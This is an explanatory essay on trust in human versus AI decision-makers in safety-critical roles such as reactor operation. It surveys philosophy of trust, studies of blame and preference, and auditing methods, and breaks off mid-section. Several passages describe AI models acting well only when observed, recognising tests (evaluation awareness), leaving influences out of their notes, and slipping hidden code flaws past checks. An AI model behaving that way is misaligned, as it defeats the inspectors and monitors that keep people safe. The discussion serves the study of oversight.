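# Human and machine decision-makers in safety-critical roles: trust, verification and bribery

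## Trust, reliance and the roles in question

A safety-critical role is a job in which one wrong or dishonest decision can kill people or cause comparable harm. Airline pilots, anaesthetists, guards at stores of weapons material and control room staff at nuclear power stations all hold such roles. The public depends on these people without knowing them, and many want some assurance about their intentions as well as their skill. As machines become able to do more of this work, people want the same assurance about them. Philosophers, management scholars and engineers have each studied parts of the problem, mostly in separate literatures.

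When an alarm shows that coolant flow is falling, a reactor control-room operator has a duty to respond, if necessary by shutting the reactor down. A manager who loses money for every day the plant is idle might want the operator to ignore the alarm, as might a foreign intelligence service that wants an accident. Either could bribe the operator or threaten the operator's family. The plant's owner might propose replacing the operator with a machine, arguing that a machine cannot be bribed. The people who live downwind would want to know whether the change makes them safer.

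The proposal is more realistic than it was a few years ago. Engineers at Purdue University have adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, which *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes as the first such experiment in the United States. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) reports on a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that uses AI to automate reactor control and to cut licensing paperwork at the national laboratories. Nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer to bring AI into their operations in 2026 and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear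 fleet* (2026) covers an AI assistant built for commercial plants with the help of industry bodies, though an assistant for plant staff is still far from replacing an operator.

An operator may fail to answer an alarm through incompetence, error or disloyalty. An incompetent operator never learned what the alarm meant. An operator who knows it well but silences the wrong panel at four in the morning has made an error. A disloyal operator reads the alarm correctly and knows what duty requires, but does otherwise for a payment or under a threat. "Disloyal" is a harsh word for someone protecting a child, but the alarm still goes unanswered. Training, clearer panels and shorter shifts reduce incompetence and error. They do little about disloyalty, which is what people have in mind when they ask about the intentions of whoever is at the controls.

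### Reliance and trust

Much of the modern philosophical discussion of trust starts from Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to shop keep buying there. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's wish to protect the profits. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. Reliance is counting on something to behave as expected, whatever the reason. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's goodwill.

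Trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one morning they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier therefore describes trust, as a first approximation, as accepted vulnerability to ill will that one thinks possible but does not expect. It has three terms: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B gets some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds that discretion, which is untrustworthy even if the babysitter means well. Residents near a reactor entrust their safety to the operator on similar terms, and a briber would be paying for the operator's discretion.

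Goodwill is an awkward requirement for an operator, who has never met most of the residents. Critics of Baier have also objected to the requirement more generally. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for professionalism alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Nor does goodwill ensure that an operator will act, since an operator under threat may wish the residents well and still ignore the alarm.

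Katherine Hawley's later account replaces goodwill with commitment. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, quotes her definition, on which to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but decline to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the difference between trust and mere reliance with a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but nobody promised any, so the colleague can't complain when there are none. Hawley allows that a role can confer a commitment, and the operator's role does, so residents who discover that a bribed operator ignored an alarm can complain that the operator failed to meet a commitment.

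Hawley holds that a person can be trustworthy in some respect simply by keeping the commitment, whatever the motive. Even if motives are no part of what trust is, the public has reason to care about them as evidence. The residents have to predict what the operator would do if offered a bribe that nobody has offered yet, and for that they need some idea of what the operator is aiming at.

Tallant offers a counterexample to Hawley's account of trust. Elizabeth orders food for an important dinner, then learns too late that the caterer, though sincere, hardly ever delivers on time. She still relies on the caterer and believes that the caterer has a commitment, so by Hawley's definition she still trusts the caterer, which seems wrong. Residents who cannot afford to move away from a badly run plant are in the same position. Tallant instead proposes that we trust someone to do something when we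 believe that they ought to do it and would do it if called upon. The conditional is useful because it covers how someone would respond to an alarm that has not yet sounded.

None of these accounts is generally accepted. For safety-critical roles, it is enough to define trust as relying on another party and also counting on that party's goodwill or integrity, so that a failure can be a betrayal.

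### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most influential division of trustworthiness in management research comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) and has three parts: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the person wants to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues say each may vary independently of the others.

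A nuclear plant operator may have passed the licensing examination, handled every simulated emergency well and run the panel for years without a slip. All of this is evidence of ability. But an operator who would take a bribe could earn the same examination marks as one who would refuse it, because the examination doesn't include a bribe. Skill can even make disloyalty more dangerous, since a very good operator knows how to make an ignored alarm look like a faulty sensor. Nuclear plants therefore vet their staff as well as testing them.

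Consistency is not enough to justify trust either. Mayer and colleagues point out that a person can be consistently self-serving. They give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict exactly what the boss will do, which is why they keep quiet. Good behaviour may also be consistent because of outside controls, in which case an observer learns about the controls rather than the person.

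In practice, people do not seem to distinguish the three qualities very well. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022), 44 participants lent real money, up to $13 a round, to a partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn a return. The partner was either a person or a small humanoid robot. In two of the five rounds, the partner sent back a disappointing sum, always the same, for one of three reasons. Some partners played badly and ran into buildings, some gathered mainly boxes that paid only themselves, and the rest played well but returned less than they had promised.

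Ratings of ability fell most after bad play. But ratings of benevolence and integrity fell by similar amounts whatever the cause, so participants marked down a clumsy partner's honesty about as much as a cheat's. Ratings differed little between human and robot partners, though after the losses participants continued to risk more money with the robot than with the human. The study had about seven participants for each combination of partner and cause, so it could easily have missed real differences, and Alarcon and colleagues call the sample underpowered. Participants could also watch the maze run, whereas the public cannot watch what happens in a control room.

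### What the public cannot see

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone else, the agent, is supposed to act. The agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different. The residents cannot see the panel that the operator sees, or what the operator did in response. Results are only partial evidence of the operator's conduct, because reactors have several layers of protection and most ignored alarms would lead to nothing, while an honest operator can have a real accident.

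The operator also has more than one principal. Residents depend on a regulator, the regulator on the company's reports, the company on a shift supervisor, and the supervisor on the operator. If the company wants the alarm ignored, an operator who ignores it is loyal to the employer but disloyal to the public. Replacing the operator with a machine leaves this chain in place and adds the firm that built the machine.

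The usual remedies, which are contracts, monitoring and changes to what people are paid for, make trust less necessary. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the more one monitors and constrains a person, perhaps beyond some threshold, the less one trusts them. A plant that recorded every keystroke and required a second operator to confirm every silenced alarm would need less trust in the first operator but more in the second and in whoever reviews the recordings.

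### Written rules and trained tendencies

"Machine" covers two very different replacements for a human decision-maker. One is a fixed control program, which might include a rule to insert the control rods if coolant flow stays below a set level for two seconds. An engineer wrote that rule, and other engineers can read it and work out what the program will do with a given sensor reading. Reactors already have automatic protection systems that shut them down in this way without waiting for anyone. Nobody can bribe such a program, so a briber would have to approach the people who write or maintain it.

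Written rules, however, do not cover every case. When alarms conflict or something happens that no engineer foresaw, plants depend on an operator's judgement. A machine meant to supply that judgement would more likely be a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text and, when given tools, takes actions. Developers train one by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, then adjusting them further so that it favours the answers they prefer. The result contains no written rule such as "report every alarm". A developer may write a description of how the model should behave and train towards it, but the tendencies that training actually produces are in the numbers, and nobody wrote them. Nguyen remarks in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people who build machine-learning algorithms do not understand their inner workings. Engineers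 can copy every number exactly and still not know what the model would do if offered a bribe.

A person's motive is what they are aiming at. Here, a machine's motive means the stable tendency that explains its choices across situations, with no claim that the machine has feelings. If a model answers every alarm while a supervisor is reading the log, a tendency to protect the plant would explain its behaviour, but so would a tendency to avoid correction. On a night when nobody is reading the log, a model with only the second tendency might leave alarms unanswered.

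*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025), which proposes a single scale for comparing trust in humans and robots, takes a similar approach. It leaves out benevolence, arguing that current robots cannot have genuine goodwill; in earlier experiments, respondents had marked nearly half of the survey items on benevolence as not applicable to robots. It also recasts integrity as "value congruence", meaning how closely the machine's weighting of evidence, constraints and goals matches that of the person relying on it. In the paper's example, a drug-dispensing robot on a children's ward gave the right doses, but nurses overrode it because its route planning put speed ahead of quiet and it kept waking the patients. Robots have such "operational values" either as an explicit cost function or as weights learned in training. The nurses could see the robot's priorities in its routine behaviour, but a tendency that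 appears only when someone offers a bribe would be much harder to detect.

It is disputed whether people can *trust* a machine or only rely on it. Nguyen argues that people trust even a climbing rope, in the sense that they stop asking whether it will hold, and that they feel betrayed when it breaks. Staff might come to treat a dependable machine the same way, but in a control room it is hazardous to stop asking whether the machine will work. Sanford Goldberg, whom Nguyen is answering, traces the sense of betrayal to the manufacturer, and *Mortal vs. Machine* likewise treats talk of a robot's benevolence as being about its designers, regulators and organisational leaders. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope needs to know whether it will hold after the use it has had, which the maker's good intentions do not settle.

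People can respond to the plant owner's proposal in three ways. One is to keep a human operator, because people can judge another person's motives in a way they cannot judge a machine's. Another is to install the machine, because inspectors can check it more thoroughly than they could check a person. The third is to withhold trust from the machine whatever the checks find, and trust only the people and institutions that are accountable for it.

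## The case for people whose motives can be judged

Residents who want to keep a human operator can concede that a machine may be more skilful, because their case is about motives. Four arguments support this case, and each has a different weakness.

### When the instructions run out

Suppose pressure in the reactor is rising and two written instructions conflict. One is to vent steam, and the other is never to release radioactive gas while the wind is blowing towards the town. The operator has to work out what the instructions were for.

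The argument has two premises. The first is that no set of written instructions covers every emergency, and the second is that when the instructions don't cover a situation, people can predict what a decision-maker will do only from its motive. If people can judge a person's motive but not a machine's, they should want a person in any role where an unforeseen emergency could kill someone.

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, defend the premise about instructions with an analogy. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and they think it naive to expect a rulebook for machine conduct to do better. Nobody has shown that an operator's duties form the kind of system that Gödel's theorem covers, so the analogy is suggestive at most. Their example from a video game is more persuasive.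 Kara, a household android, has to obey the father of the family and look after his daughter. She can follow both rules until the father attacks the girl. An operator who answers to a company, a regulator and a town can easily face a similar conflict.

The claim that only motive predicts conduct is harder to accept. An operator who badly wants to save a town may still misread a gauge. Even skilled people with the same motive can make different choices. Hidalgo and colleagues describe a decision-maker responsible for a coastal town of 10,000 people as a tsunami approaches. The decision-maker can try to evacuate everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success, or save half of the town for certain. Two officials who both want to save as many lives as possible could disagree, and no one could tell from their motives which of them would gamble.

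The argument is also stronger against a fixed control program than against a language model, which will produce some answer to the conflict over the steam, perhaps a sensible one. The objection to a language model has to be that nobody can tell what tendency is behind its answer, and this objection holds only if people's tendencies are easier to judge.

### Reading another person

A manager interviewing an applicant for a control room job knows from experience how debt, resentment or loyalty to a friend can influence a person. The argument has three premises: people share a nature, anyone who shares another's nature can infer the other's aims by considering what they themselves would want in the same situation, and nobody shares a nature with a machine. The conclusion is that people can infer one another's aims in this way but cannot infer a machine's.

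Philosophers call a version of this the argument from analogy for other minds and associate it with John Stuart Mill. The usual objection is that it generalises from a single case, one's own. A more practical difficulty for a control room is that the method works best on typical people, while the residents are worried about an exceptional one. Most people would not endanger a town for money, so an interviewer who imagines being in the applicant's place will tend to conclude that the applicant wouldn't either. A dishonest applicant also shares the interviewer's nature, and so knows what an honest applicant would say. How often interviewers detect this deception is an empirical question.

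The method is also misleading for some machines. A language model has learned from human writing, so it can produce the sentences that a conscientious operator would write after a frightening night. Readers will almost automatically infer that the writer is conscientious. A person usually writes such sentences out of fear or a sense of duty, but the model writes them because of its training, which may have favoured them for some other reason.

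### Conscience and something to lose

An operator who lets a reactor overheat may die in the accident, go to prison or have to live with having killed the neighbours. The case for people rests on the premises that conscience restrains them even when nobody is watching, that the prospect of loss restrains them when somebody might find out, and that a machine has neither restraint. If so, a person in a safety-critical role has reasons to behave well that a machine in the same role lacks. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) makes the point about loss, describing machines as "having neither anything to lose nor anything to gain".

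Having something to lose makes people more careful in ordinary times, but it also makes them easier to coerce, which is a problem for the argument. It is hard to bribe a decision-maker with nothing to gain, or to threaten one with nothing to lose. An operator's child gives the operator a reason to keep the plant safe, but also gives a foreign intelligence service something to threaten.

Conscience does not have this defect, since nobody can take it hostage, but it is less reliable than the argument requires. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) notes, from earlier psychological research, that people who know several moral principles can pick the one that suits them and still feel that they have acted well. For example, an operator who takes money to silence an alarm might reason that the alarm is usually false and that their family needs the money.

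### Refusing an order

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and troops went to the National Assembly, where lawmakers voted within hours to end it. Some commanders refused orders. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. On this account, governments have always depended on soldiers and officials who may refuse an unlawful order or carry it out as slowly as they can, and replacing them with AI systems may leave nobody to refuse.

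People in authority sometimes give wrongful orders. The argument is that people should keep the jobs through which such an order would have to pass, because human subordinates can recognise it and refuse, while a machine that serves whoever commands it will carry it out. The argument does not depend on the machine having bad motives of its own, and Forethought stresses that an AI system perfectly loyal to someone staging a coup would be catastrophic.

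A manager who wants a reactor alarm ignored has to persuade the human operator, who may refuse and may also call the regulator. If the operator is a machine, the manager needs only the cooperation of whoever can change its instructions.

The South Korean case is evidence that some people refuse wrongful orders, but it does not show how often they do. On the same night, other soldiers obeyed and forced their way into the Assembly building. A coup also needs thousands of people to cooperate, so a few refusals in the right places can stop it. But a control room at night has only a handful of staff, and one compliant operator may be enough for an alarm to go unanswered. People who are free to refuse a wrongful order are also free to refuse a proper one, and a briber can pay them to do so. The premise about machines holds only for machines that obey every instruction, and developers can train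 a model to refuse some.

### How people judge the same act

All four arguments concern what people ought to want. Hidalgo and colleagues measured how people actually respond when a human and a machine behave in the same way. They recruited 5,904 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and showed them short stories. Participants were randomly assigned to read about a person or a machine, and the wording was otherwise the same. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version. They rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, whether they liked whoever did it, and whether they would have done the same.

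In one version of the tsunami story, the decision-maker tried to save everyone and failed, and many people died. Participants liked a politician who did this more than an algorithm that did, thought the politician's decision was more moral, and were more likely to say they would have made the same choice. Yet they rated the two decisions as equally intentional. Participants also viewed the politician more favorably when the risky attempt succeeded, but judged the two almost identically when the decision-maker took the safe option and saved half of the town. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that participants saw the unlucky politician as someone who had tried to do the right thing, and the unlucky algorithm as a defective system.

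In stories about biased hiring or university admissions, participants judged a person more harshly than a machine, though they also gave a person more credit for correcting the bias. They tended to see a person's action as clearly deliberate or clearly accidental, but usually gave machines middling ratings for intention. As a result, they excused a human driver more readily than a self-driving car for injuring a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a falling tree.

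To summarise dozens of such stories, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted an equation to more than 27,000 individual judgements:

wrongness = B₁ × harm + B₂ × intention + B₃ × (harm × intention)

Hidalgo and colleagues summarize their results by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They estimated how much weight harm, intention and the combination of the two carried in judgments of wrongness, separately for people and for machines. Wrongness runs from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong), and harm and intention run from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme). The weight for harm alone was 0.345 for machines and 0.182 for people, so a purely accidental disaster counted almost twice as heavily against a machine. The weight for harm combined with intention was 0.303 for machines and 0.513 for people. With all three weights included, changing an extremely harmful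 act from accidental to fully intentional added about 0.35 to its wrongness if a person did it and about 0.13 if a machine did.

Hidalgo and colleagues call the summary a simplification, since intention mattered somewhat for machines too. They also admit that their statistics make a "heroic assumption" by treating harm and intention as fixed features of a story, when participants' ratings of both shifted depending on whether the story was about a person or a machine. The participants were all American and were reacting to a few sentences on a screen. The researchers also repeated an older experiment in which people had blamed a human for diverting a runaway trolley to save several lives and blamed a robot for failing to. They found only a slight difference, which could have been due to chance.

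In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) analysed 625 valid responses from people in the United Kingdom. Participants read a description of Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. By changing a few words, the researchers made the machine seem more or less capable of planning and acting (agency) and of feeling (experience). Participants then judged Alice's part in nine stories, most of them from the earlier book.

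The machine's agency affected how wrong its acts were rated. By the fitted equations, an extremely harmful but wholly unintended act scores about 0.58 for wrongness when committed by a machine with little agency, 0.41 by a machine with a lot, and 0.37 by a human. Describing the machine as able to feel had no effect that held up in both versions of the statistical analysis.

That finding is a problem for the argument from conscience. If people judged one another by intention because they believed others could feel guilt, they should also have judged a machine more by intention when it seemed to have feelings. But Zhang and colleagues did not test guilt or remorse separately, and they think those feelings might still matter.

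Readers of a story run no risk themselves. Kox and colleagues put 44 students, mostly Dutch, through a simulated military patrol in which a partner led the way and warned of explosives. Half the students had a virtual soldier as their partner, and half had a virtual four-legged robot. Partway through, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because the team was losing time. Each student went on two patrols and heard one explanation on each.

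The explosion lowered students' ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. On patrols where the partner later blamed the sensor, benevolence fell from 3.8 to 3.1 on a five-point scale after the explosion, then returned to 3.8 after the explanation. On patrols where the partner admitted to a choice, benevolence fell from 4.0 to 3.2 after the explosion, then to 2.7 after the explanation. Integrity followed a similar pattern, except that the admission left it roughly unchanged. Students forgave a partner that had failed to see the danger much more readily than one that had seen a risk and accepted it on their behalf.

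Kox and colleagues expected the students to treat the soldier and the robot differently, in line with Hidalgo's results, but found no difference. With 22 students for each kind of partner, the study could have missed a modest one. The researchers suspect that the partners seemed rather alike because both were characters on a screen. Another possible reason is that this robot explained itself in the first person, whereas the machines in Hidalgo's stories gave no reasons. A machine that gives reasons may well seem to have the kind of agency that Zhang and colleagues found to matter. If so, people will judge a machine by its motives once it states them. The students could not check the robot's explanation, which the researchers had written.

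### When people choose the machine

People can blame a machine more for an accident and still want one in charge. Chugunova and Luhan gave 212 participants, nearly all students, a real choice with money at stake. Participants first earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. They were then paired anonymously online, and each said whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to split the pair's earnings. The human was an uninvolved participant who received a flat fee and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people the researchers had surveyed about what would be fair.

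Participants chose the algorithm 63 percent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected this to depend on fear of bias, so in some sessions they gave the human a possible reason to favour one participant over another. Everyone had earlier picked one of two paintings, and in these sessions everyone could see who had picked which. Psychologists have found that even a bond this trivial can lead people to favour their own side. Participants in these sessions still chose the algorithm 64 percent of the time, and the figure was almost the same whether the human was likely to favour them or their partner.

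Participants were nevertheless slightly happier with the humans' decisions, even after Chugunova and Luhan allowed for how much each person had gained or lost. They most disliked divisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness, which made up 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions and 3 percent of the humans'.

A majority preferred the machine, though apparently not because they distrusted human motives. But the human in this experiment had no stake in the outcome and nobody offered a bribe, and a shared taste in paintings is very different from a payment to ignore an alarm.

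Research on people with stronger grounds for suspicion is mixed. A study of policing by Miller and Keiser, reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), found that Black respondents in the United States rated an algorithm's decisions as fairer than those of humans only when they felt that the humans did not represent their group. For *What determines public support for algorithmic governance solutions (AGS) in an autocracy?*, Karpa and Rochlitz surveyed 3,124 people in Kazakhstan in March 2025 and found that 78 percent approved of using algorithms in government. Support rose further when the researchers presented the algorithms as a remedy for corruption. This is the closest recent evidence that people who worry about corrupt officials turn to machines. However, the respondents were reacting to a claim that the machine would cure corruption, and people under an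 autocratic government may be reluctant to criticise its plans.

However, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) found in *Support for AI in Public Administration* that people in Britain and Japan who trust their government more are also more willing to accept AI in its administration. This makes sense because officials choose the machine, set its instructions and decide when to overrule it, so a citizen who thinks the officials are corrupt has little reason to trust a machine they control.

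The comparison also depends on which machine people have in mind. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports the results of a Collective Intelligence Project survey about AI of 1,052 people in 68 countries. In the survey, 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28 percent for elected officials. But only about 38 percent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, so a good many people trust a chatbot as an adviser without wanting it to govern them.

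Opinions like these are easy to change. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making makes the use of AI seem less problematic* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in several European countries, in which reminders of the limits of human decision-making made people see the use of AI as less of a problem. The researchers warn that trust in such systems should depend on how well they perform, since reminding people of human weakness doesn't improve the machine.

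### A reason or a habit

A decision-maker's motives are evidence of what it will do next, so the students on patrol had good reason to treat the two explanations differently. Someone can replace a weak sensor, but a partner that puts speed ahead of the team's safety will probably do so again.

The distinction is just as useful for a machine in the control room. If it misses an alarm because of a loose cable, an engineer can fix the cable, but if it ignores the alarm because it was trained to put output ahead of safety, it will ignore the next one too. Residents therefore have good reason to ask about motives whether the operator is a human or a machine. This justifies preferring a human only if human motives are easier to discover, which none of these experiments tested. They recorded participants' impressions of motives but didn't check whether those impressions were accurate.

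Some of the results look more like habit. Participants who rated the politician's gamble and the algorithm's gamble as equally intentional still thought better of the politician. A few words about what a machine could do changed how harshly people judged it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing department could use such wording to deflect blame. People also infer one another's motives from little evidence. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI manager and a human manager disagreed about an employee who had refused to help a selfish colleague. Participants sided with the AI over the human only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. The researchers tentatively suggest, without having measured it, that people suspect a human judge of prejudice or hostility but see a machine as merely applying a rule.

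Most of this research also concerns whom people blame after the event, whereas the residents have to decide beforehand whom to rely on. They might find it easier to forgive a well-meaning operator than a machine after an accident, but that does not make the accident any less likely. Most of them will also never meet the operator. If anyone judges the operator's motives, it will be an interviewer, a supervisor or a vetting officer, so the residents' preference for a human is only as good as those people's ability to identify applicants who would take a bribe.

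## The case that machines can be checked better than people

The case for putting machines in safety-critical roles starts from how thoroughly they can be checked. An inspector can examine a machine for months, whereas a vetting officer has an application form, some references and a few hours with the applicant. The case doesn't depend on machines having better motives than people, because a decision-maker that outsiders can examine thoroughly may be safer than a better one that they can't.

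### An incorruptible official

Isaac Asimov gave an early version of this view in his 1946 story "Evidence", reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950). An opponent claims that Stephen Byerley, a prosecutor running for mayor, is a robot. After Byerley wins, Susan Calvin, who studies robot minds for a robot manufacturer, tells him that a robot would make the best possible official. Every robot in Asimov's stories obeys the Laws of Robotics, which forbid it to harm a human, so Calvin thinks a robot in office would be "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice". Albania's government made a similar claim about the AI minister it appointed in 2025.

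Calvin is confident because she knows which laws her firm builds into every robot brain. She could not know anything comparable about a human candidate. Yet the people in the story can't even establish whether Byerley is a robot. He blocks an attempt to X-ray him, citing his civil rights. His conduct doesn't settle the question, because a robot that never harms anyone behaves just like a very good man. Then a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, which a robot could not do to a human, and Byerley knocks him down. Calvin declares Byerley human, but she later points out to him that a robot could have thrown that punch if the heckler was also a robot.

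Byerley admits that his own campaign spread the rumour that he could not hit a man, hoping somebody would challenge him. The public accepted a test that the candidate had arranged. A company that designs the only tests for its own reactor operator is asking people to do the same.

In the next story of the collection, machines run the world economy and have begun to give odd answers. The research director says that no human can check them, because engineers used each machine to calculate a more complicated successor and repeated this ten times. Language models are more like these machines than like Byerley, because developers have to find out a model's tendencies after training.

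### Rivals who inspect together

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, set out a modern version of the view on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks AI could become more transparent than people, so that parties who distrust one another could each confirm how a system works. His main example is an army or police force made up largely of machines. Such a force would have no commanders like those who refused orders in Seoul, so Shulman wants rival factions to audit the machines jointly, explore how they would behave under different principles, and approve their motives by a large supermajority before relying on them. He compares this to election supervision in the United States, where both parties are represented because neither would accept a referee chosen by the other.

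Instructing such an army to obey the law would not be enough. Shulman points to crises in Latin America in which the president and the congress opposed each other, the supreme court took one side or split, and the army decided the outcome by picking a side. The factions would have to agree beforehand on what the machines should do in such a crisis, and the auditors would have to check whether the machines would do it.

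At a nuclear plant, the company, the regulator and the town could each appoint examiners and give them a copy of the same machine. Examining a human operator this way would be impractical, because the operator would get tired and would know most of the questions after a few interviews.

A joint audit works only if every party has full access to the machine and enough skill to examine it. Shulman thinks the hardest case is a country or company that is well ahead of its rivals. It may refuse to hand over its model, which is the source of its bargaining power, and the rivals may not know how to examine the model if they get it. Shulman doubts that even Russian or Chinese agencies could find every flaw in a piece of ordinary software as large as Windows.

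As a partial remedy, Shulman suggests that a weaker party could use its own, less capable model to cross-examine the stronger one, since it is often easier to check an argument than to find one. Strict rules would help, such as making the stronger model predict an experiment's result before running it. Shulman cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the language model GPT-4 tried to slip hidden flaws in code past a series of checks. The checks had some success but were not perfect.

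Most voters could not understand a model's numbers even if they had them, so Shulman says each faction needs experts it already trusts among the people who build or audit the system. Residents near a reactor would likewise have to trust their own examiner, but they would take less on faith than if only the company had examined the machine.

### What an inspector can do to a machine

An inspector can make an exact copy of a language model and offer it a bribe thousands of times, varying the sum, the excuse or the time of day. Each trial can start from the same state because the copy keeps no record of earlier trials unless the inspector allows it, whereas a human operator would remember the first offer and be on guard for the second. However, the results apply only if the plant installs the model that the inspector tested, with the same instructions and tools. The inspector can confirm that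 the numbers that make up the installed model match those of the tested one by comparing a short digital fingerprint calculated from them, but the next update will change the fingerprint and may also change how the model behaves. Identical copies also have the same flaws, so they may all fail together.

The inspector can run these trials without endangering anyone by connecting the copy to a simulated control room in which coolant flow is falling, a manager writes that the alarm is a nuisance, and a stranger offers money. Some police forces run similar stings on their own officers, but each one takes staff and planning, and colleagues soon hear about it. Testing the copy in a simulation assumes that the machine would behave the same way in the plant. Some language models can identify a situation as a test or a possible test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that does this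 might refuse a bribe in the simulation but accept one in the plant.

Once the machine is on duty, the plant can log every sensor reading and message it receives and everything it writes, including its working notes. An employer cannot do this with a person, whom a briber can approach at home. The log helps only if it is complete, so the machine must have no unlogged way to send or receive messages. A person or a second machine also has to read the log, and if a second machine does, the plant needs to know that it is reliable. The first machine's notes may also leave out what influenced its choice.

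A developer can keep every document that a model learned from, whereas no employer has a full record of how an applicant came to be honest or dishonest. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that two rivals could inspect all of this data and then repeat the training to confirm that it produces the same model. Shulman thinks this is too optimistic. People have planted flaws in software whose source code anyone could read, and even a record of every change and every team meeting might not expose such flaws. The records still help, because a saboteur has to keep all of them consistent and may slip up. For inspection to work, the developer must keep full records, and the inspectors must be able to recognise a few harmful documents among a vast number of harmless ones.

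Inspectors can also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings rather than its outputs. There is no equivalent for people, since no brain scan shows whether an applicant would take a bribe. To answer the residents' question, interpretability methods would have to distinguish a tendency to protect the plant from a tendency to avoid correction. The evidence on whether they can do this has to come from how audits have performed in practice.

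Vetting officers look for things that could be used to pressure a person, such as a child who could be threatened, a mortgage or gambling debts. A machine has none of these, so the usual means of pressure don't work on it, unless training has left it with an aim of its own that a briber could serve. The engineers who can change the machine do have families and debts, so the plant still has to vet them.

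### What checking costs

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that society could hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people, and with less effort, because it could monitor them more effectively and automate the evaluation. Society may also see less need to protect a machine's right to lie, and may accept harsher punishments for its lies. Unlike Byerley, who could cite his civil rights to refuse an X-ray, a control-room machine would have no such rights. Evans and colleagues propose adjudication bodies to rule on challenged statements and certification bodies to assess whole systems.

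Evans and colleagues chose a standard that limits what their argument can show about motives. They call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness because an inspector can check a statement about coolant flow against a gauge without knowing what the machine believes. A system with a strong incentive to report normal flow may also come to believe that the flow is normal, and would then pass a test of honesty even if it was wrong. Since no system is always right, they would forbid only "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

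All of this makes a machine's reports easy to check. A machine could still report every reading truthfully and take money to leave an alarm unanswered. Inspectors can automate a test for that too, since a computer can record whether the machine answered the alarm. It is harder to work out why the machine did or didn't answer, which inspectors need to know to predict its response to an offer that nobody has tested.

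The savings also depend on scale. A convincing simulated control room costs far more than a job interview, so the interview may well be cheaper for one post at one plant. But inspectors can reuse the simulation for every new model, and a model that passes could work at many plants, whereas each human operator needs separate vetting.

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture evaluation bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. A reactor company would have a similar motive to influence whoever certifies its machine. Automating the evaluation makes this danger worse in one respect, because a person who can alter the evaluator can change every result at once, which is easier than bribing a hundred human examiners.

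### Proof instead of testing

An inspector's trials can't cover every situation. Formal verification is a way to close that gap. Engineers describe the program and a desired property mathematically, then use software to prove that the program has the property for every input of a given kind. For a simple shutdown rule, the property might be that the program orders the control rods to be inserted whenever coolant flow has stayed below the limit for two seconds.

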